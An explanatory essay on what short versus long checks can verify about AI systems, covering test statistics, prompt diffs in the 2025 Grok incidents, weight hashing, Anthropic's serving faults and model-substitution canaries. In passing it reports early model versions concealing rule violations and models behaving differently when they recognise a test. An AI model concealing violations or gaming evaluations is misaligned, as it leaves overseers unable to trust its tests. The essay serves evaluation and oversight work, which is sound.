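# What can be verified about an AI system in an hour versus a month

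## What a check can establish, and the arithmetic of a short test

Verifying an AI system means finding out whether a stated claim about it is true. The system consists of a trained model and the settings around it, such as the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the filters on inputs and outputs, and the tools the model may use. Developers verify systems before release, buyers before purchase, and regulators when something has gone wrong. Most of them work against a deadline. When a release is days away or the system has just misbehaved in front of customers, someone has to report what they know before anyone can finish a full investigation.

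That person usually has time only for a check, which is a narrow test of one stated claim that takes minutes to a day. An audit is a broad investigation in which people gather several kinds of evidence and follow up on what they find. How far a check can go depends at least as much on the kind of claim as on the time available.

### Four kinds of claim

An identity claim is a claim that the system now running is the one somebody tested, with the same model and configuration. Such claims are often false. Most customers reach a model through an endpoint, an internet address to which their software sends requests, and they cannot see which system answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may change the hardware, software or model even behind endpoints that promise a fixed version. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection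 in LLM APIs*, queried 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed a case in which requests for one model went to a different one.

The method uses prompts on which two possible first words of the answer are almost exactly tied, so even a slight change to the model changes which word it picks. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method does make errors. In trials on deliberately altered models, it scored an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one about nine times in ten.

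A presence claim is a claim that the system can do X, or does X. One genuine example is enough to prove it. If a model has once produced working instructions for a poison, it can produce them, and the evaluator only has to confirm that the example is real and came from that model.

A rate claim is that the system does X less often than some stated frequency p. An absence claim is that it never does X, or that it has no hidden aim. No finite number of clean runs can prove an absence claim. A system that fails on average once in every 100 × n runs will still complete n runs without a failure 99 times out of 100, however large n is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) similarly argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not an upper bound.

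Hidden aims are even harder to rule out. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model adapts to the test, passing does not identify its aims, because two models may behave the same in every tested situation and differently elsewhere. More runs of the same kind do not tell them apart. Anyone who wants to claim absence therefore has to settle for a claim about rates or find evidence other than clean runs.

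### The arithmetic of clean runs

Suppose a system fails on any one run with probability p, and that the runs are independent. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A tester who has seen no failures in n trials can use that result to set an upper limit on the failure rate, p. The convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system with a failure rate above the bound would probably have failed at least once during the test, but this does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

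Runs of 12 seconds each, one after another, come to 300 in an hour. If all 300 are clean, the bound is 3/300, or about 1%. A month of testing at a slightly faster pace gives 300,000 runs, and if all of those are clean the bound is about 0.001%. A thousand times more runs buys a bound a thousand times lower, with no economy of scale. The chance of seeing at least one failure looks like this:

| True failure rate | 300 runs (an hour) | 7,200 runs (a day) | 300,000 runs (a month) |
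|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 7% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 26% |

An hour is enough time to catch a fault that occurs once in a hundred runs, but a fault that occurs once in a thousand escapes about three out of four hour-long checks. Whether that matters depends on how heavily people use the system. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.001% means 10,000 failures daily. Anthropic has reported a rate that low in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), which says early versions of the model tried to conceal rule violations in under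 0.001% of interactions.

The bound can't be calculated without n, the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a published "0%" with no denominator and no rounding convention does not even establish that the count was zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. Developers could easily publish the bound. For example, zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57%.

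What an observation shows depends on the claim being tested. One harmful output in 520 runs proves that the system can produce harmful output. But if the question is whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, the same result favors 0.5% by a factor of nearly seven under Kaur's formulas, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average.

A short test can also yield more than a count. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that the model would produce the harmful answer to each test prompt. This probability is often small but above zero, even for prompts the model nearly always refuses. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This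 method improves on the rule of three, but it depends on real queries coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, and on ten values that vary from one test set to the next.

### Missed failures and false alarms

So far the arithmetic assumes that whoever reads the outputs recognises every failure. The reader is a person in a small test and usually another AI model acting as judge in a large one, and both miss failures. The detection power of a check is the probability that it raises an alarm when the fault is present. Let d be the detection power on a single run, meaning the chance that the reader flags a failure that has occurred. Each run then raises an alarm with probability p × d instead of p. The detection power of the whole check becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n, and if no run raises an alarm, the upper bound on p is 3/(nd). After 300 runs without an alarm, the bound is 2% if the judge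 catches half of all failures and 10% if it catches a tenth.

Testers can measure d with a positive control, by running the procedure on material known to contain the fault and counting the alarms. A judge that flags 20 planted failures out of 20 has, with 95% confidence, a detection power of at least 86% on failures of that kind. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build reference models for this purpose but almost never report the resulting detection rate, and argues that a clean result cannot be weighed without it. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

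A false alarm is a flag on a run in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one clean run in a thousand. In 300 runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%, and a person can check it in a few minutes. In a month's test of 300,000 runs, there will be about 300 false alarms. If the true failure rate is 0.001%, those runs will contain about three real failures, so someone has to read about 300 records to find three. A longer test therefore needs a more accurate judge or much more human reading.

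A high false-alarm rate also weakens the evidence from a clean result. Kaur compares two hypothetical campaigns in which an expert tries repeatedly to provoke harmful behaviour, adapting each attempt to the last. Both succeed against 90% of unsafe models, the figure testers like to publish, but the first succeeds against 10% of acceptable models and the second against 85%. A single failure of the first campaign shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds as much when the question is whether a harm rate is 0.1% or half that. Five failures in a row of the second campaign shift the odds by a factor of less than eight.

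### Where the assumptions fail

Runs are seldom independent. Test writers produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one wording well tends to handle the others well. The usual correction divides n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. Veterinary researchers apply the same formula to cows from the same herd, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains. With 300 prompts made from 12 templates, 25 to each, and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 300 runs are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this substitution as a first approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Evaluators often neglect such details. *A Calibrated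 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Testers can also easily count the wrong thing. For its model Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts led to a harmful response. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but Kaur points out that nobody can recover it from what Anthropic published. Similarly, a hundred probes from an expert count as one trial if each is shaped by the last.

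In real use, an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks over many steps, may build on its earlier attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task of four steps and a test in which the agent fails all ten tries at each step. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support a claim that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at any step in real use than it did in the test, and the test does not check this assumption.

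Test prompts differ from real use, and more runs may not help at all with this problem. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match what real attackers send. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose a condition that always causes failure appears in one test run in 10,000 but in one real use in ten. A tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Three hundred runs will almost certainly show no failures, so the rule of three will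 give an upper bound of 1%, although the failure rate in use will be 10%.

Testers can respond by focusing on the cases they expect to fail. The *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes the equivalent in animal health, where inspectors focus on the animals most likely to carry a disease. This finds faults faster, but the failure rate among hand-picked cases is not the failure rate in use, so the method is better for showing that a fault exists than for estimating how often it occurs.

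Finally, the model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, judge that this already threatens the validity of some audits. A positive control does not fix the problem if the reference model cooperates with the test and the model being checked does not.

### Calendar time, expert hours and computing budget

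"We had a week" can mean three things. Calendar time is the time from the start of the work to the deadline. Expert hours are the working time of people who can design tests and interpret results. The computing budget is the machine time that the testers can pay for. More of one can only partly make up for less of another.

Testers can do independent runs in parallel instead of spreading them over a month. A thousand copies of a model, each doing 300 runs, finish 300,000 runs in an hour, for the same computing budget as the month-long version. On the arithmetic alone, this gives the same bound of 0.001%, provided the testers can pay for it and the provider does not cap their requests.

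It does not change the other limits. A task that takes an agent ten hours still takes ten hours, and a tester who must see one result before designing the next experiment still has to wait for it. Reviewing 300 false alarms at ten minutes each takes 50 expert hours, whether they arrive over a month or all at once. Extra copies also don't reduce the correlation between runs from the same template. With 12 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of runs can never exceed 120, however many rewordings are tested, so the bound can't fall below about 2.5%. Lowering it further would require new templates, which people have to write.

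Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators get anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. They say longer periods are valuable mainly because they let evaluators design purpose-built tests, and rerun, adapt and debug them. This work takes expert time, which a larger computing budget does not replace.

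Even parallel runs are not enough for the gravest risks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to pursue hidden aims, notes that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, that takes three billion clean runs. The thousand copies would need almost 14 months to complete them, and the result would still rest on every assumption in the previous section. The critique adds that no known method can establish such a low failure probability in conventional safety-critical systems by testing outputs alone.

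### Access and the four quick checks

A tester's access matters as well as the time available. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, which sometimes include the model's written reasoning. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the internal values the model computes as it runs). Charnock and colleagues also describe a grey-box level, with limited access to internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers mostly get black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

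White-box access can help with the snow problem, because a tester may be able to detect a dangerous internal state directly instead of waiting for a bad output. But estimating the risk still takes many samples. Even with a perfect detector, Srivastava's formula gives nearly a million samples for estimating the risk in use to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, though a smaller number may be enough. Taylor and colleagues report that simple detectors are coming into production use, while more advanced white-box methods are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical work.

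Four checks can be done within an hour or a day. A configuration diff compares, line by line, two versions of a system's settings, such as its system prompt, filters, tools and routing. A behavioural canary is a fixed set of prompts that the operator reruns on a schedule, comparing the answers with a stored baseline to detect change. A spot probe is a small set of prompts or tasks that a tester runs once to look for a named behaviour. An interpretability query examines the model's activations to answer a narrow question, for example with a detector trained to recognise one concept. Only this last check needs white-box access.

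## Comparing configurations: the Grok prompt changes of 2025

A configuration diff is the natural first check when a system suddenly starts behaving badly. Elon Musk's company xAI had this problem twice in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that answers users of the social network X when they tag it in a post. Both times xAI traced the problem to the instructions it was sending the model, not to the model itself. In May someone had edited the system prompt, and comparing the old and new versions would have revealed the edit immediately. In July a change to other software brought back old instructions, and outsiders who read the published prompt blamed a different line from the ones xAI later named.

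### May: an unauthorised edit

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the Grok bot's prompt without permission. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court and experts have rejected.

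Outsiders quickly worked out what kind of fault it was. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about white genocide. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and Grok's kept making nearly identical points (Newsday, 2025). Such a small test worked only because the fault was so frequent, and it could not show what the new instruction said or who had added it. xAI's statement did not give the wording either, or explain how the company had found the instruction.

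Grok stopped talking about white genocide within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and xAI restored the earlier prompt but did not say when. Some effects may have lasted longer. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI did not say whether the same edit was responsible.

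Late on 15 May xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, since whoever made this edit had bypassed the existing process, and to set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

In February, users reading the prompt had already found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and blamed an employee who had not asked for confirmation.

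### July: old instructions return

Over the weekend of 5–6 July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to the weekend update and its new line, which xAI removed that Tuesday. The inference was reasonable because the line was new and its wording fitted Grok's behaviour.

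Late on 11 July xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The company said it had updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, unintentionally adding outdated instructions to Grok's input. *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the statement, lists eleven of them. Staff noticed bad responses on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m., so the change was live for about 16 hours.

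To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove part of a system to see what changes. It blamed three of the eleven lines, which did not include the weekend's "politically incorrect" line. The first was an instruction to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The second was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

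This explanation rests on xAI's word, because the statement includes no ablation results. It is consistent with xAI's later decision, on 15 July, to return to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, reported in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. That would be a strange choice if the company believed this instruction had caused the trouble.

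### Carrying out a diff and a removal test

The work starts with a list of everything besides the weights that shapes an answer. The list includes the system prompt, filters, tools and the rules for routing requests to one model or another. It also includes the documents or posts that the software retrieves and adds to the input, sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and default settings such as how long the model reasons before answering.

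The operator saves a dated copy of each item whenever it changes. When something goes wrong, ordinary version-control software can show in seconds every line that differs between the current copies and the last good ones. Making the list and keeping it complete takes much longer.

The most useful thing to record is the full text that reaches the model after every piece of software has added its part. The file containing the system prompt may not have changed on the night of the July update, but xAI would have seen the added lines if it had compared the full input at 10 p.m. with that at midnight.

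Next, to find out which change matters, the tester collects prompts that triggered the bad behaviour, along with any surrounding conversation, and confirms that they still trigger it. Then, for each changed line, the tester makes a copy of the configuration with only that line removed and reruns the prompts on it. If the behaviour disappears in one copy, the line removed from that copy is the likely cause.

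A few reruns are enough for a fault as frequent as May's, but rarer faults need more. Suppose the bad behaviour appears in one run in ten and the diff shows eleven new lines. Running the full configuration 30 times, and doing the same for eleven copies that each omit one new line, takes 360 runs, or 72 minutes at 12 seconds each. Removing a harmless line doesn't fix the fault, but there is a 4% chance that the fault won't appear in any of that copy's 30 runs. With ten harmless lines, the chance that at least one wrongly appears to cause the fault is about 35%, so the tester should repeat the runs for any such line before naming it as the cause.

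If either of two lines is enough to cause the fault, removing one line at a time will not fix it, because the other line still causes it. The tester can then start from the last good configuration and add the new lines one by one, but that fails if two lines cause the fault only in combination. Testing every combination of eleven lines would take 2,048 versions, and running each version 30 times, one run after another, would take more than eight days. xAI did not say whether any of its three lines was enough on its own.

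A developer can fix the system without waiting for these results. The diff shows what to undo, and restoring the last good version removes the line that caused the problem along with the harmless ones. In July, xAI deleted the whole set of added instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad responses to confirm that the problem was gone.

### Checking the weights with a hash

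Comparing settings does not show whether the weights have changed, but a cryptographic hash can show this in minutes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

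The developer computes the fingerprint of the weights file when testing ends and stores it somewhere safe from tampering. Later, anyone with access to the file can compute its fingerprint again and compare the two. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can compute their fingerprint in under two and a half minutes.

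A matching hash proves that the file is the same, but not that the server answering users has loaded it. If the hashes differ, that doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed. For example, converting the weights to a less precise format to save memory changes the hash even if users would hardly notice. Customers who reach the model only through an endpoint cannot compute the hash and have to rely on statistical tests of the model's answers.

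xAI said that the change behind July's fault was independent of the underlying model, so the hash of the weights would still have matched while Grok was praising Hitler. From that match, investigators would have known to look at the settings.

### Why a diff does not predict behaviour

Two of the prompt lines that came under suspicion in July were an instruction to reply like a human and a line about politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed only the first of these, but someone reviewing the text alone would probably have blamed the second, which looks much more dangerous.

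The New York Times tested the effect of Grok's prompts more systematically. Its reporters took system prompts that xAI had used at different times, applied them to Grok through its developer interface, and asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, in line with Musk's complaints that Grok was too "woke". But about a third had moved to the left, according to the newspaper's report, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version that runs without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the slant came largely from the prompts. The reporters compared whole prompts, so they could not tell what effect each line had.

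Weeks of testing can miss the effect of one line in a system prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, so the company released the change on 16 April. After users complained about Claude Code's quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Several more weeks of the original tests would probably have found nothing, because they did not measure what had got worse. The withdrawal may also have needed checking, since InfoQ (2026) reported that a Reddit user still found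 the instruction in the prompt after Anthropic's announcement.

### Changes that nobody recorded

A diff covers only the listed components. Two other faults in Claude Code that spring lay outside the system prompt. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. From 26 March a bug made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

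Retrieved material can change without anyone at the company changing a setting. Soon after the July incident, xAI found that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the internet when a user asked for its surname. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) records that the search picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Comparing two versions of the settings would not have revealed the meme, although xAI could reduce the problem by adjusting the prompt.

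Sometimes outsiders can't tell which component changed. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested xAI might be using other controls, such as further training. Testing that explanation with a hash would have taken minutes but required access to the weights.

### Published prompts and the promises of May

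Published prompts let outsiders do part of this work. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with 4.7, Willison (2026) turned the company's archive of prompts into dated files and compared the two models' prompts line by line. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their most advanced systems. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of some tools and did not apply to customers using its models through the developer interface.

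xAI's published prompts were little help with July's fault. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about telling it like it is was nowhere in their history. Some of the other restored text was there. The prompt xAI published in May also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Staff updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from what was running. Willison recommended updating it automatically with each release. An automatic copy would still have missed July's instructions if it contained only the prompt file and not the text that other code added.

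The promise to review prompt changes was aimed at employees who edited the prompt directly. In July a code update brought the instructions back, and someone reviewing that code would not necessarily have seen the sentences it would add. Of the three remedies, only round-the-clock monitoring did not depend on knowing where a fault would enter. Staff did not notice the bad responses until the next morning, and the bot then stayed on for at least three more hours.

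This fault was introduced after release, so a longer test of the model beforehand could not have caught it, but a short test of the whole system after each update might have. xAI could have kept a few dozen sample threads, some containing hateful posts, and compared the text sent to the model and the replies before and after the update. The company said it already tested Grok's prompt and tools against the range of people who use X, but it did not say whether the 7 July update had gone through those tests.

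## Repeated fixed tests: Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers for weeks, although the models had not changed. Anthropic traced the decline to three faults in the systems that serve the models, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. The company already tested its updates before wide release, but those tests did not detect the decline users reported. A behavioural canary, a fixed set of prompts rerun regularly, might have detected the faults sooner, depending on how noticeably each one degraded the answers.

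### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives dates for all three faults, but a share of requests only for the routing error.

| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Sampling bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25–26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
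| Symptom | Poorer answers, with no single telltale sign | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out |
| Fix | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing error sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted many more, and the worst hour came two days later. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had long runs of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18%, and the fix did not reach all customers there until 18 September.

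The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A model produces one token, which is a word or piece of a word, at each step, and the wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear.

The sampling bug also affected TPU servers. Before choosing a token, the system finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to do this. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. A December 2024 workaround for a different problem had accidentally hidden this fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

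Anthropic learned of the decline mainly from its users. The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company began investigating only when they became more frequent and persistent late in the month. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find and isolate the bugs. The company first saw the sampling bug in Haiku 3.5, then recognised it in complaints about Opus 3. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

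### Why the existing tests missed them

Before releasing an update to everyone, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and released the update to a small "canary" group of users. Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. When it does, a benchmark that scores only the finished task records a success. The evaluations were also noisy, so a small drop did not stand out.

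Privacy rules limited engineers' access to user conversations, particularly those that users had not reported. The complaints were confusing because three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, because the company had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

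Anthropic developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions, and said it would run them continuously on the live service, where a routing error can show up. Running the old evaluations for longer would not have solved most of the problem. Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Mike Hearn, an outside engineer, thought this approach relied too heavily on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes him noting an apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic tests of single pieces of code. A unit test comparing the approximate method with an exact one might have exposed the sampling bug in seconds, but only if it used a batch size that triggered the bug.

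### The complaints of spring 2026

The lesson held only in part when users complained about Claude Code in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic could confirm immediately that its serving systems were unaffected. The problems were in the product built on top of them, with the lower default reasoning effort, the bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and later the instruction to keep answers short.

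As in 2025, the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation, each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, and at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug lasted 15 days, and the lower effort setting lasted 34 days. These faults entered through a different part of the system from the one where Anthropic had improved its checks.

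This time the company promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the public version of the product. It also found that a quick check might have caught the reasoning bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the faulty code changes to review, along with the other code needed to understand them, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

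### Comparing two sets of answers

A model normally chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt vary, and a behavioural canary needs a rule for deciding when they have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a two-sample test. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to a trusted reference and to the service, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The reference can be a copy of the published weights on the tester's own machine, or the service itself at an earlier date.

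To measure the difference, the test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Let A be the average count for two answers from the reference, B the average for two answers from the service, and C the average for one of each. The test statistic is

A + B − 2C.

If nothing has changed, mixed pairs match as often as pairs from the same source, and the expected value is zero. If pairs from the same source match at 20 positions on average and mixed pairs at 17, the value is 6.

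Chance alone will often push the value a little above zero. To find out how far, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recompute the statistic, and repeat this a thousand times. The tester raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection power of 77.4% against models that a provider had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). It was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after 42 steps, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

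In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Each audit with one set of prompts cost at most a dollar.

### Cheaper tests and smaller changes

Later methods need far less text. Some services return each token along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its top candidates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these numbers. They fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because servers process many users' requests together. The test therefore compares averages over several requests and uses the same shuffling procedure to set its threshold.

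This was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Across 290 altered models, the test scored an altered model as more changed than the original about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' method. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. The researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details. The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

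Chauvin and colleagues test for changes using near-tie prompts, which require only the text of the model's answers. Each test collects three answers to each of five prompts, and running it hourly costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The test ranked a model altered by a single step of fine-tuning as more changed than the original 87% of the time. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

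A larger change is model substitution, in which a provider sells one model under the name of another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the possible substitutes as a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a different company's model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

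Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, detect such swaps by asking a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Even when told to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The auditor sends five questions 50 times each and compares the counts with a stored record of the genuine model's choices. The researchers tested all 240 possible swaps among 16 recent models. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Making the stored record took 5,000 requests and cost at most $0.96.

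These tests work best when a change affects every request. Anthropic's routing error affected only some requests. When 0.8% were misrouted, a 15-request test like Chauvin and colleagues' would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. In the worst hour, the chance would have been 93%.

### How long a canary takes to raise an alarm

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, calculate how many requests it takes to detect a substitute model that handles only a fraction ε of the traffic. If the substitute has probability q of giving an answer that the genuine model would almost never give, the arithmetic of clean runs applies with a failure rate of εq, so halving ε roughly doubles the number of requests needed. If the two models' answers overlap and the tester has to detect a small shift in their frequencies, halving ε quadruples the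 number. In trials with commercial models, a 40% share of substituted answers took about eight requests to detect and a 5% share took about 64, which is close to a doubling for each halving of the share.

The same reasoning applies to a serving fault. Suppose a fault hits 1% of requests and spoils the answers to half of them. An operator who sends 200 canary prompts an hour would then get one spoiled answer an hour on average.

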